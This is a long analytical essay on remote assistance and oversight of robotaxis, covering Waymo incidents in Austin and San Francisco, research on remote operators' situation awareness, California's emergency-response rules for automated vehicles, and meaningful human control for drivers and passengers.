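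No remote agent could have answered fast enough to prevent this. The agent became involved after the Waymo had stopped in its lane, called 911, and later gave the car directions to the kerb further up the street, where it stayed until the police arrived.

Both cars were stationary when the agents became involved, so speed doesn't explain why one intervention went well and the other badly. The tasks were different. After the collision, the agent knew something had happened and could act without resolving a fine detail in the camera images. An unnecessary emergency call would have done little harm. Moving the car took more judgement because an injured child was nearby, but the agent could take time over it. In Austin, the agent's decision depended on one visual detail, and misjudging it put the car back in motion.

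The collision is also relevant to the argument about filters, because the Waymo hit a child who came out from between vehicles even though its collision avoidance was running and it was driving below the speed limit. That is a good reason not to accept working sensors as a substitute for stopping at a school bus. The NTSB's findings on this collision are also preliminary, and NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash.

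### Arriving in the middle of a scene

The Austin agent lacked what psychologists call situation awareness, a person's working picture of what is going on around them. In the standard account, by Mica Endsley, it has three levels: noticing the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. At the bus, the levels would be seeing the flashing lights, realising that students are boarding, and expecting that one might run across the road.

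A driver builds this picture gradually. Someone sitting in the Waymo would have watched the bus slow down and the stop arms swing out, but a remote agent joins after this has happened. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* argues that the agent is likely to start with a poorer picture, because a video link doesn't convey everything a driver sees, hears and feels, or a sense of how events have unfolded. The agent does get some information a driver wouldn't, such as data from the car's other sensors and the rest of the fleet. The argument is theoretical, but the disadvantage it describes is easy to see in the Austin case.

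In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) studied what people take in from a remote scene by asking them to describe it. Ten people watched eight videos of driving on motorways, rural roads, residential streets and other main roads. When each video stopped, they said aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers chose this method because fixed questions limit what people report. Waymo's prompt was a fixed question of this kind. With ten participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that open questions lead to better decisions, but it suggests that someone should test whether they do.

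Remote drivers have a harder version of the same problem, because they need to understand the scene before they start driving. *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to Get into the Loop*, by Reisinger, Wilbrink and colleagues, examines how much warning a remote driver needs when a Level 4 vehicle hands over the driving during a trip. It reports benefits from adding visual information from the vehicle to the driver's display. Giving the driver enough time is harder when the car is still moving than when it has already stopped, which counts against the idea that remote drivers could spare a vehicle from stopping.

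### Several cars and better screens

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint interfaces for helping automated vehicles through road works. Each of the 23 participants tried all three, with up to four vehicles needing help at once.

This set-up differs from Waymo's, where software gives an agent one request at a time from a queue the agent doesn't see. The agent sees a series of unrelated streets, each for a few seconds, while a person with four cars on one screen can keep some memory of each. Comparing the interfaces can't show which arrangement produces more wrong answers.

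Better displays can help, depending on the goal. In the largest of these experiments, *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024), 148 people drove remotely through a simulated city, using a camera either at a driver's eye height or on the roof. With the roof camera, participants finished most tasks faster and found the work less frustrating and less mentally demanding, but they had just as many collisions. This matters for anyone buying control room equipment, because staff could prefer a new display, and work faster with it, without judging traffic any better.

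Other designs seem to help more. A dissertation from the German Aerospace Center, *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, reports that remote operators had fewer collisions with other road users, a lower mental workload and better situation awareness with an improved workplace. It also recommends working out in advance which display features suit which kind of request. In the school bus case, for instance, a request about signals could open with an enlarged view of the lights and the last ten seconds of video, so that the agent wouldn't have to decide to rewind.

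Touch can also alert a distant person to hazards. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), participants monitored autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft for hazards, with warnings they could see, feel or both. Warnings they could feel, with or without visual ones, improved situation awareness and did not increase workload.

The improvement is in how the participants rated themselves, however. The study used a questionnaire called the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which combines three ratings:

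situation awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention).

People who feel they understand the scene and have attention to spare get a high score whether or not they are right. The Austin agent might have scored well. The same caution applies to the NASA Task Load Index, the usual measure of workload, in which people rate how demanding and frustrating a task was. These ratings are a good way to find out whether a job is tolerable for people who do it all day, but they provide little information about how often the answers are wrong.

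### From the simulator to the street

Nearly all of these results come from simulators or recorded video, where mistakes hurt nobody and the participants know they are in a study. Tests with real vehicles are closer to road conditions, but the difference can be small. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people remotely drove a full-size vehicle around an obstacle course three times, using a different display each time. Most were university students, and 13 had little or no experience of remote operation. They had as long as they liked to get used to the vehicle beforehand, the weather was consistent, and the only other vehicles were parked outside the circuit. The researchers then asked about usability and workload. This is a fair way to compare displays, but it can't show how well a person suddenly connected to a vehicle on a busy street understands what other people are about to do.

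The agents in Austin and Santa Monica, by contrast, were trained staff dealing with real traffic, but investigators learned of these cases because something had gone wrong. An error rate can't be calculated from them, or from Tesla's three crashes under remote control.

*What is worse than a back seat driver* (2026), a British paper, proposes asking under what conditions people should operate vehicles remotely, instead of whether they can. On the evidence so far, conditions are more favourable when the car is stopped, the agent has time to check before answering, and a wrong answer would do little harm. For the school bus prompt, only the first condition was certainly met.

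A direct test of remote judgement would not be hard to design. Waymo already trains agents with recordings of real events. It could mix recordings with known answers, including buses with their lights on and off, into a normal shift and count the wrong answers. It could then feed the wrong answers to the ADS in simulation and count how many it accepts. The main obstacle is the number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that agents are wrong less than once in 1,000 answers, a company would need about 3,000 answers in a row without a mistake. That is far more than a laboratory study with 23 volunteers could collect, but a modest number for a company with about 70 agents on duty around the clock.

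## What happens when many cars stop at once or block an emergency?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of the city's traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services.

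Waymo at first treated this number as confidential, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and released it three weeks later. The number counts stops, and one car could stop several times. San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* instead describes it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. Waymo says some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, because the commission's definition can also include a car held up in ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the others, of which there were at least 63, someone had to go to the car and move it.

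The count also leaves out how long each stop lasted, so a three-minute stop counts the same as a 50-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### How a precaution caused a backlog

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo has said its software usually resolves a question before an agent responds, but the cars that sent requests that day waited at the junction until somebody answered.

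Waymo says this worked well enough until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

The city's records suggest the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, reports that a fire crew was first blocked at about 2:20 pm. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. This is plausible because empty cars returning to a depot still have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

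The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. In seven of the incidents, Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes.

### Three blocked emergency crews

The fire department's dispatch records list three cases in which a Waymo got in the way. The first was at the substation, where firefighters had to move a car so that more crews could get in.

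At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff phoned Waymo's first responder hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached the scene 40 minutes late. The filing doesn't include the patient's outcome.

The third case was a fire near Grant Avenue in Chinatown. At 5:32 and 5:37, dispatchers sent automated vehicle companies messages to avoid the area. A Waymo still blocked Grant Avenue completely and delayed one fire crew. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

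Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day.

Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed the hotline too. That can't be the whole explanation, because on 8 June 2025 dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then as well. The hotline should also have been easy to staff, since two hours and 36 minutes of calls over five hours is about half a line in use on average, and much of that was waiting time. A few people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly every call immediately, although moving the cars would have taken longer.

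### Why spare capacity runs out so suddenly

The backlog of requests from the cars is a harder problem. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had 70 agents on duty at any time. The other inputs in this example are invented. If an agent spends 30 seconds on each request, they can handle 120 an hour, so 70 agents can handle 8,400. If 800 cars each send a request every two minutes, they generate 24,000 an hour, which would take at least 200 agents to answer.

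The queue would eventually level off, because a waiting car doesn't send a new request. The 70 agents would give 140 answers a minute, so each of the 800 cars would get one about every 5 minutes and 43 seconds. If a car drove for 90 seconds after each answer before needing another, it would stand still for the remaining 4 minutes and 13 seconds. About 590 cars would be stationary at any moment, and every wait would exceed the commission's two-minute threshold.

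Seventy agents could have kept up even if all 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer and had taken place within two hours. So perhaps answers took much longer than 30 seconds, cars sent several requests at the same junction, or few agents were free because they were also serving other cities. Waymo refused to tell the supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

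On an ordinary day, a company can staff for average demand because its cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose each of the 800 cars sends two requests an hour, for a total of 1,600. If the requests are independent, the hourly total will typically vary by about 40, the square root of 1,600. Fourteen agents could cover the average, and 20 would leave ample spare capacity. Larger fleets are easier to plan for because the variation shrinks relative to the total.

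A blackout removes this advantage because every car has the same problem at the same time. In the example, each car goes from two requests an hour to 30, so 20 agents would face 15 times their usual work. Adding cars no longer evens out the demand for agents and only raises the peak.

The event that stops the cars can also disrupt the facilities and people needed to recover them. Waymo's facilities lost power, so it had already started returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm. Blocked streets slow down the teams sent to fetch cars, and the firefighters who might otherwise have pushed stopped cars aside had 58% more calls than usual over those 24 hours.

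### What Waymo changed

Keeping 200 agents on duty for a rare emergency would be expensive, and Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. They can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross more junctions without confirmation. The company told the March hearing that it had also given hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

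This is a sensible fix for a blackout, but it means cars will cross more dark junctions without a human check. Waymo's accounts of the day don't include how often an agent told a car not to go. If agents almost always approved, the check did little except delay the cars.

The fix will help less in a different disaster. After an earthquake, a car might need to know whether a road is passable or whether there is a gas leak, and marking the signals as dead would not provide that information. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be derelict if they didn't demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. He also suggested in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. San Francisco wants the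 state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, so it is hard to accept Waymo's claim to the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address.

### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

A smaller version of this happened in San Francisco in 2023, when around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not move. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes that case in a collection of published incidents. It also describes an incident in Austin in 2024, when several automated vehicles responded to severe weather by pulling over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

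Bringing a car to a minimal risk condition makes it less likely to hit something, but Tandon and colleagues argue that this approach assumes everyone else can work around a stationary car. In 2026, after a shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, an automated vehicle stopped in the road in front of an ambulance crew, and a first responder had to steer it away. There was no collision, so a safety record based on crashes would not include the incident.

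However, moving out of the way isn't always safer. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts this case alongside the stalled cars. Neither "stay put" nor "clear the lane" would have worked as a fixed rule in both Austin and San Francisco. The right choice depends on things the car may not detect, such as a person underneath it or an ambulance two streets away.

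Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters. Their collection contains only reported incidents, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. A car that obeys gestures would also need a way to tell a police officer from a person in a similar jacket.

### Who can give orders in California

California's AB 1777 gives emergency crews a way to reach the people responsible for an automated car. The legislature passed it in 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. Its emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, so they did not apply during the blackout.

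Emergency response officials include dispatchers and crews on the street. The table combines the statute, as published by FindLaw (2025), with the rules that California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets for cars.

| Order or request | Who may give it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the emergency phone line | Emergency response official | Answer within 30 seconds; be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as directed |
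| Request through the car's voice link | Emergency response official near the car | Connect them to remote staff within 30 seconds, with the same abilities |
| Emergency geofencing message | Emergency response official | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
| Manual override, if the car has one | Police or firefighter | Allow them to immobilise or move the car, and train them to do it |
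| Notice of noncompliance | Police or other peace officer | Send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

The people who answer must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a call centre that only takes messages would not be enough. They don't need to drive the car remotely, because a company can let the official move it instead. The rule is therefore compatible with Waymo's decision not to drive its cars remotely, but firefighters may have to keep moving robotaxis. Waymo and the city agreed at the March hearing that first responders already do this too much.

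The override rule applies only to cars that have an override, and it names police and firefighters. A paramedic who works for a private ambulance company can phone for help but has no clear right to move the car. Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the statute's voice-link and override requirements, but not from its phone-line or geofencing requirements.

An emergency geofencing message must specify a place and how long the restriction will initially last. The company is legally required only to send its fleet a direction within two minutes. California DMV's announcement described a stricter rule, under which cars may not enter the area and any car inside must leave. An earlier draft did prohibit cars from operating there, but California DMV changed that definition after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute. Under the final wording, a company that sends the direction after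 90 seconds has met the deadline even if one of its cars is still blocking the street.

On Grant Avenue, the car was still there after dispatchers had sent two messages to avoid the area. A direction to leave is little help when a car is waiting for an agent or has no way out. The 30-second phone rule would have helped more if the person who answered could get the car moved.

### What happens if a company doesn't comply

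The main penalty is a restriction on the company's permit. The DMV can reduce the number of cars, limit the hours or places in which they operate, or require a person on board. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, normally after 30 days' written notice. It can act immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", which California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. Under the statute, the DMV cannot renew a permit or let a company expand into new conditions unless the company certifies that it meets the emergency requirements. This restriction may be the most effective one for a company that wants to grow quickly.

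When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV's only formal choices were to suspend or revoke the permit. It negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead. The new rules add smaller penalties, which let the DMV order a cut like that.

Notices of noncompliance deal with individual traffic violations. Until July, California police who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer can now leave a notice with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene, or send it to the company's address. The officer can request a priority review if the car's driving seemed dangerous.

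Unlike a ticket, a notice carries no fine or penalty points. It does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute it, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025). The DMV said it would investigate each notice and decide whether the company needed to fix anything, The Washington Times (2026) reported. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict or remove its permit.

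The weakest point is how the notice reaches the DMV. The company has to submit the notice, which is evidence against itself, and it risks its permit if it misses the deadline. But police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly found no clear way for police to check that the company had submitted it. Requiring police to send a copy would easily fix this.

Notices would have been little use during the blackout, because an officer directing traffic at a dark junction has no time to write one for every stalled car. Most of the 1,593 stops would also not appear in the DMV's new immobilisation reports, which cover only cars that a human had to drive or retrieve.

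### Texas asks for plans

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets.

California's 30-second deadline is easy to check because a dispatcher can time the call, but it applies only once somebody has a problem. A good plan could prevent the problem, for example by setting the number of unanswered requests at which a company stops sending out cars. On 20 December, 55 minutes passed between the surge Waymo describes and its decision to suspend the service. A plan that only lists phone numbers would not have shortened that delay. San Francisco's request to the state utilities commission is more specific than a general call for plans, because it includes consultation with local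 agencies, exercises, and updates whenever the fleet or service area expands.

### Should emergency crews be able to take control?

Without such powers, a firefighter facing a stalled robotaxi may have to try several ways of getting it moved. SFMTA describes crews walking up to the car and using hand signals, then trying to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. Meanwhile, nobody is doing that firefighter's normal job. The obvious solution is to let crews take control immediately.

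A tool that makes it easy for a firefighter to move a car could also make it easy for someone else. In 2023, activists in California immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, without hacking anything or impersonating anyone. A convincing fake order to a car could do more harm, particularly if it sent the car somewhere with a passenger inside.

The DMV requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". That covers an attack on the car, but an emergency geofencing message goes to the company. The statute allows the message to be sent by any commonly available means of communication and sets no method for checking who sent it. The company has only two minutes to respond, which leaves little time to investigate, so it would do best to prepare beforehand. After an official gives notice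 of wanting to send messages, the company has 30 business days to get set up, and it could use that time to register the agency's phone numbers and agree on a secure channel.

Real officials can also misuse the power. A police department could declare a large area off limits for longer than necessary, which would leave people there without a ride. The law limits these messages to sudden, unexpected events that demand immediate action, and requires the initial duration to be based on a reasonable assessment. But it doesn't give the company a procedure for contesting a message or require the official to publish a reason afterwards.

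The more harm a false order could do, the more carefully a company should check it. A false message to avoid a few streets causes some detours, so the company can obey first and verify later. Immobilising a car is riskier because it could leave a passenger in danger or block a road. The company should check an order before moving an occupied car or handing over its controls, but the check can be quick. Remote staff can look for a fire engine through the car's cameras or call the dispatcher back on a known number.

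So far, slow responses have caused more documented harm than false orders. A slow response delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, while the cone protests mostly left cars stopped in the street. That supports California's decision to set short deadlines. But a fake firefighter would have the same 30-second access as a real one, so there is also a good case for recording every order, including who gave it and what the car did next.

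## Does outside control leave the people in the car with any control of their own?

A passenger in the back of a Waymo can't steer or brake. Waymo's remote staff can't steer it either, except with the 2 mph tool for moving a stuck car. If control means steering, no human controls the car for most of the trip. But the passenger chose the destination and the company decided how the car drives, so both seem to have some kind of control.

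Philosophers have tried to define this looser kind of control. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to keep control of decisions to attack. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) applies these conditions to cars.

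A system meets the tracking condition if it behaves according to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, where "reasons" covers intentions, goals and plans. For example, a passenger wants to get home without being frightened, and a cyclist wants plenty of room. A car can track these reasons without anyone operating it, as long as it drives accordingly and would drive differently if the reasons changed.

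The tracing condition concerns who could answer for the car's behaviour. It requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that they may be morally responsible for the results. Both conditions can be met to varying degrees.

The theory deliberately leaves open whose reasons count, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues consider a decision for society. They offer a scale that orders people by how close their reasons are to a particular behaviour. A driver's intention to overtake is close, for example, while a legislator's aim of reducing road deaths is distant. The scale can help engineers see whom a car is responding to, but it can't settle a disagreement between a passenger and a company.

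### A driver who has to take over

A Level 3 system tracks its driver's reasons well while everything is going smoothly, because it lets a driver who wants to stop watching the road do so. When the system issues a request to take over, safety depends on whether the driver can respond in time.

Drivers take between 2 and 26 seconds to take control of the car, according to research cited in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023). At 60 mph, a car travels 54 metres in 2 seconds and about 700 metres in 26. The minimum of several seconds in SAE's definition is enough for a quick driver but perhaps not for a slow one. Calvert and colleagues call the driver's responsibility in such cases "nominal", because the manufacturer and the law assign it to someone who may be unable to act on it.

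Training might help, but it isn't clear who would provide it. Researchers on the project that Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe compared drivers' skills with those each automation level demands, and found the critical mismatch around Level 3. In a focus group, 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure people understand the driver assistance in the cars they buy. The examiners did not want to teach learners to monitor automation, because monitoring takes extensive training and a temperament that not everyone has. The group was small and discussed simpler systems than Level 3, but examiners know what ordinary drivers can learn.

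The same paper describes a way to score tracing on a six-point scale. Researchers rate everyone involved on four aspects, take the highest rating anyone has for each aspect, and then take the lowest of those four results:

tracing score = lowest, over the four aspects, of the highest rating that anyone has for that aspect.

The ratings below are invented, with 6 as the best.

| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Higher of the two |
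|---|---|---|---|
| Operates the car | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Is involved in the driving | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Understands the system | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Understands their moral responsibility | 2 | 6 | 6 |

This car gets a perfect 6, even though its driver barely understands it and its engineer can't reach the brake. A stricter method would find each person's lowest rating and take the highest of these, which here is the driver's 2. That may be too strict for an organisation whose members share their knowledge. But a driver who has only a few seconds to take over can't consult the engineer, so the stricter score is more realistic in that case.

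### What Tesla drivers told researchers

The most detailed evidence on how people handle this kind of responsibility comes from Level 2 cars, where the driver must supervise constantly. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) is based on 103 interviews with people who drove Teslas with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. They sat in the driver's seat with a wheel and pedals, so the results don't directly apply to robotaxi passengers or remote staff.

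The interviewers found most participants through Tesla groups on social media and spoke to them over Zoom for an average of 78 minutes. Researchers at Delft University of Technology left out four interviews in German and analysed the other 99. To study tracking, they searched the transcripts for remarks about four safety features. They compared each remark with Tesla's description of the feature and noted whether the driver felt safe and trusted the feature. To study tracing, they looked at answers about keeping hands on the wheel, staying alert, being ready to intervene and accepting responsibility.

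Over 80% of the relevant remarks about lane keeping and blind spot monitoring described a feature that worked as Tesla intended and that the driver trusted. Remarks about emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. Some drivers credited these features with preventing a crash, while others described braking for no visible reason or a failure to react to debris. Sometimes a feature did what Tesla intended but the driver still felt unsafe, for example when the car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. In such cases, the car's behavior tracks the manufacturer's reasons better than the driver's.

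The tracing results are more worrying. Thirty-nine participants mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one, while 16 said it depended on which system they were using. One driver rested their hands under the wheel on the highway and jiggled it when a prompt appeared. Some participants admitted hanging a weight on the wheel to fool the sensor. Yet drivers generally accepted that they were responsible, and one expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot.

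Drivers also tended to be more alert when using FSD Beta, because they trusted it less than Autopilot. So drivers may supervise a better system less carefully. As an invented example, suppose a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and drivers fail to catch 2% of them, so two get through. If engineers halve the mistakes to 50 but drivers relax and miss 6%, three get through. A large enough improvement in the software would outweigh the loss of attention, but a modest one might not.

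Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control, and that giving drivers moral responsibility is not enough to keep them vigilant. The second conclusion seems well supported, since people who accepted responsibility also described looking away. But the study doesn't show how common this is. Its participants were enthusiasts in the United States and Canada describing their own behaviour, and the interviewers had not designed the questions to test this theory. The data is also several years old, and Tesla's software has changed since.

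Another problem is that the researchers took both their choice of the driver as the responsible person and their criteria from Tesla's instructions. So they could find out whether drivers follow Tesla's rules, but not whether Tesla has made the right person responsible.

Automation also gave some of these drivers more control. A participant with no peripheral vision on the right said the blind spot display made it harder to accidentally merge into another car.

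### What a passenger can do

A robotaxi passenger has no duty to supervise the car and has far fewer controls than a driver. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, a passenger can end the trip early by tapping "Pull over" in the app or on the screen, and the car will find a safe place to stop. They can also call support at any time. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes Waymo as saying that passengers can change the destination or add stops during the trip, and that they can call 911 through the app, a step that also alerts support.

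By the tracking condition, this is a reasonable amount of control. The car changes its route or stops because the passenger wants it to. But the passenger can only make requests, and the ADS determines how and when to carry them out. Someone who feels sick may have to wait while the car finds a place to stop. An emergency button that stopped the car immediately would give the passenger more control, but it could leave the car in a live traffic lane.

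The door gives passengers more direct control, at least once the car has stopped. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that passengers sometimes leave without closing the door, and companies then have to pay nearby gig workers to close it. This suggests that an open door can keep a robotaxi where it is, even if the company wants it back on the road.

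Being able to get out doesn't help a passenger when the danger is outside the car. If someone on the street threatens a taxi passenger, the driver may be able to reverse or edge away. A robotaxi passenger can ask for help, but Jalopnik describes nearly all the passenger's tools as indirect. In 2024 guidance, Waymo told riders who feel threatened that the car may stay stopped until the police arrive. That may be the safest choice if someone is standing in front of the car, but the passenger may want the car to drive away.

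The passenger doesn't meet the tracing condition and doesn't need to. People can ride in lifts without understanding them, as long as someone else understands them and takes responsibility. For a robotaxi, that person has to be someone at the company.

A trained remote assistant is an obvious candidate to meet the tracing condition, because the assistant knows more about the ADS than any passenger and can affect what the car does next. But the assistant may not know what will follow from an answer. To meet the condition in the Austin school bus case, the agent would have needed to understand that "No" could send the car past the bus. The engineers who wrote the prompts have more control than an assistant who knows only how to answer them.

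### Cars without a steering wheel

On 30 July 2026, US federal regulators cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in robotaxis with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years but still needs state and local approval. It had already been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

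On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla itself certified that the car meets all the federal safety standards that apply to it, and the federal government did not approve the design in advance. NHTSA opened an audit of the basis for that certification the day service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply to the Cybercab. Tesla has answered NHTSA's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version contains no information.

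A missing steering wheel makes little difference to someone who rides in the back and isn't supposed to drive. It matters more to firefighters, who can't move a stalled robotaxi by getting in and driving it. Zoox's remote staff can't drive its vehicles either, so a stuck one may have to wait for someone to come and recover it.

If Tesla's remote operators can drive the Cybercab, as they can the company's other robotaxis, the only person able to steer the car would be outside it.

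NHTSA has also proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and ABC News reported in July that the proposal was still pending. Most robotaxi passengers already can't reach a pedal. But removing the pedal from privately owned cars would take away something owners have always had, a way to stop the car without relying on its software.

### When the passenger doesn't answer

Sometimes remote staff can't find out what a passenger wants. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on the way home from a party in Los Angeles. The trip took six minutes. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Almost an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked whether he was all right.

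Carlson and Lung report that this happens often enough for Austin's police and firefighters to call such passengers "sleepers". The city recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about 11 a month. Without the number of rides, we can't tell how likely a passenger is to become one. But every few days, a crew had to treat a passenger who might simply be asleep as a possible medical emergency.

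A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger's shoulder, but remote staff can only talk to the passenger and look through the interior cameras. If they get no response, company protocols often require them to call 911. This makes sense for the passenger, because a needless visit from firefighters is embarrassing, while a missed overdose could be fatal. But it burdens the city, because crews sent to the car are unavailable for other emergencies.

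A company could reduce that burden by sending its own staff to wake people. But the delay would be dangerous for the few who are seriously ill, and remote staff can't reliably tell on a screen who is ill and who is asleep. A more promising idea is for staff or software to check on passengers while the car is still driving, and try to wake anyone asleep before the car is parked with nobody able to reach inside.

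In terms of tracking, the assistant who called 911 went against Kasendar's probable wish at that moment to keep sleeping. But he presumably also wanted someone to notice if he was dying. Checking on him served that more important reason, and most passengers would probably agree to such a check if asked beforehand.

### Whose wish prevails?

Usually the passenger decides where to go and when to get out, the ADS decides each movement of the car, and the company can end the trip. Most disagreements that reach the news are about the company's power.

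Waymo ended Sam Schwartz's ride early, according to Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short*, which cites Business Insider. Support told him to get another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". Waymo said its operations team had learned of a "planned protest activity", but gave no details. Schwartz got a refund, but had to walk back to his hotel with his wife, who has trouble walking long distances.

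Waymo may have had a good reason to keep its car away from a protest, but the car did not respond to the passenger's reasons, and leaving two people on foot was a poor way to protect them. The passenger could speak to support, but the operations team had already made the decision. A taxi driver who refuses to go further at least has to hear the passenger's objection, and might agree to drive around the protest.

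In July 2026, Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and alerted the police when two 15-year-old passengers were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it (Neuman, 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*). The car stayed in a parking lot until officers arrived (Police1, 2026, *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*).

Many taxi drivers would also have stopped and called the police. If passengers are shooting at people from a car, even with water beads, the safety of other road users matters more than the passengers' wish to continue the trip. The case is harder to judge as a precedent, because a company that can stop a car over toy guns can also stop it over something less serious, and passengers have little say in what justifies a stop. Companies could help by publishing their grounds for ending a trip or holding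 a car for the police, and by giving passengers a way to challenge the decision afterwards.

Remote staff and the ADS can also choose different paths, in which case the ADS's choice is supposed to prevail. But the ADS may accept a person's wrong answer to a factual question, as it did in the Austin case.

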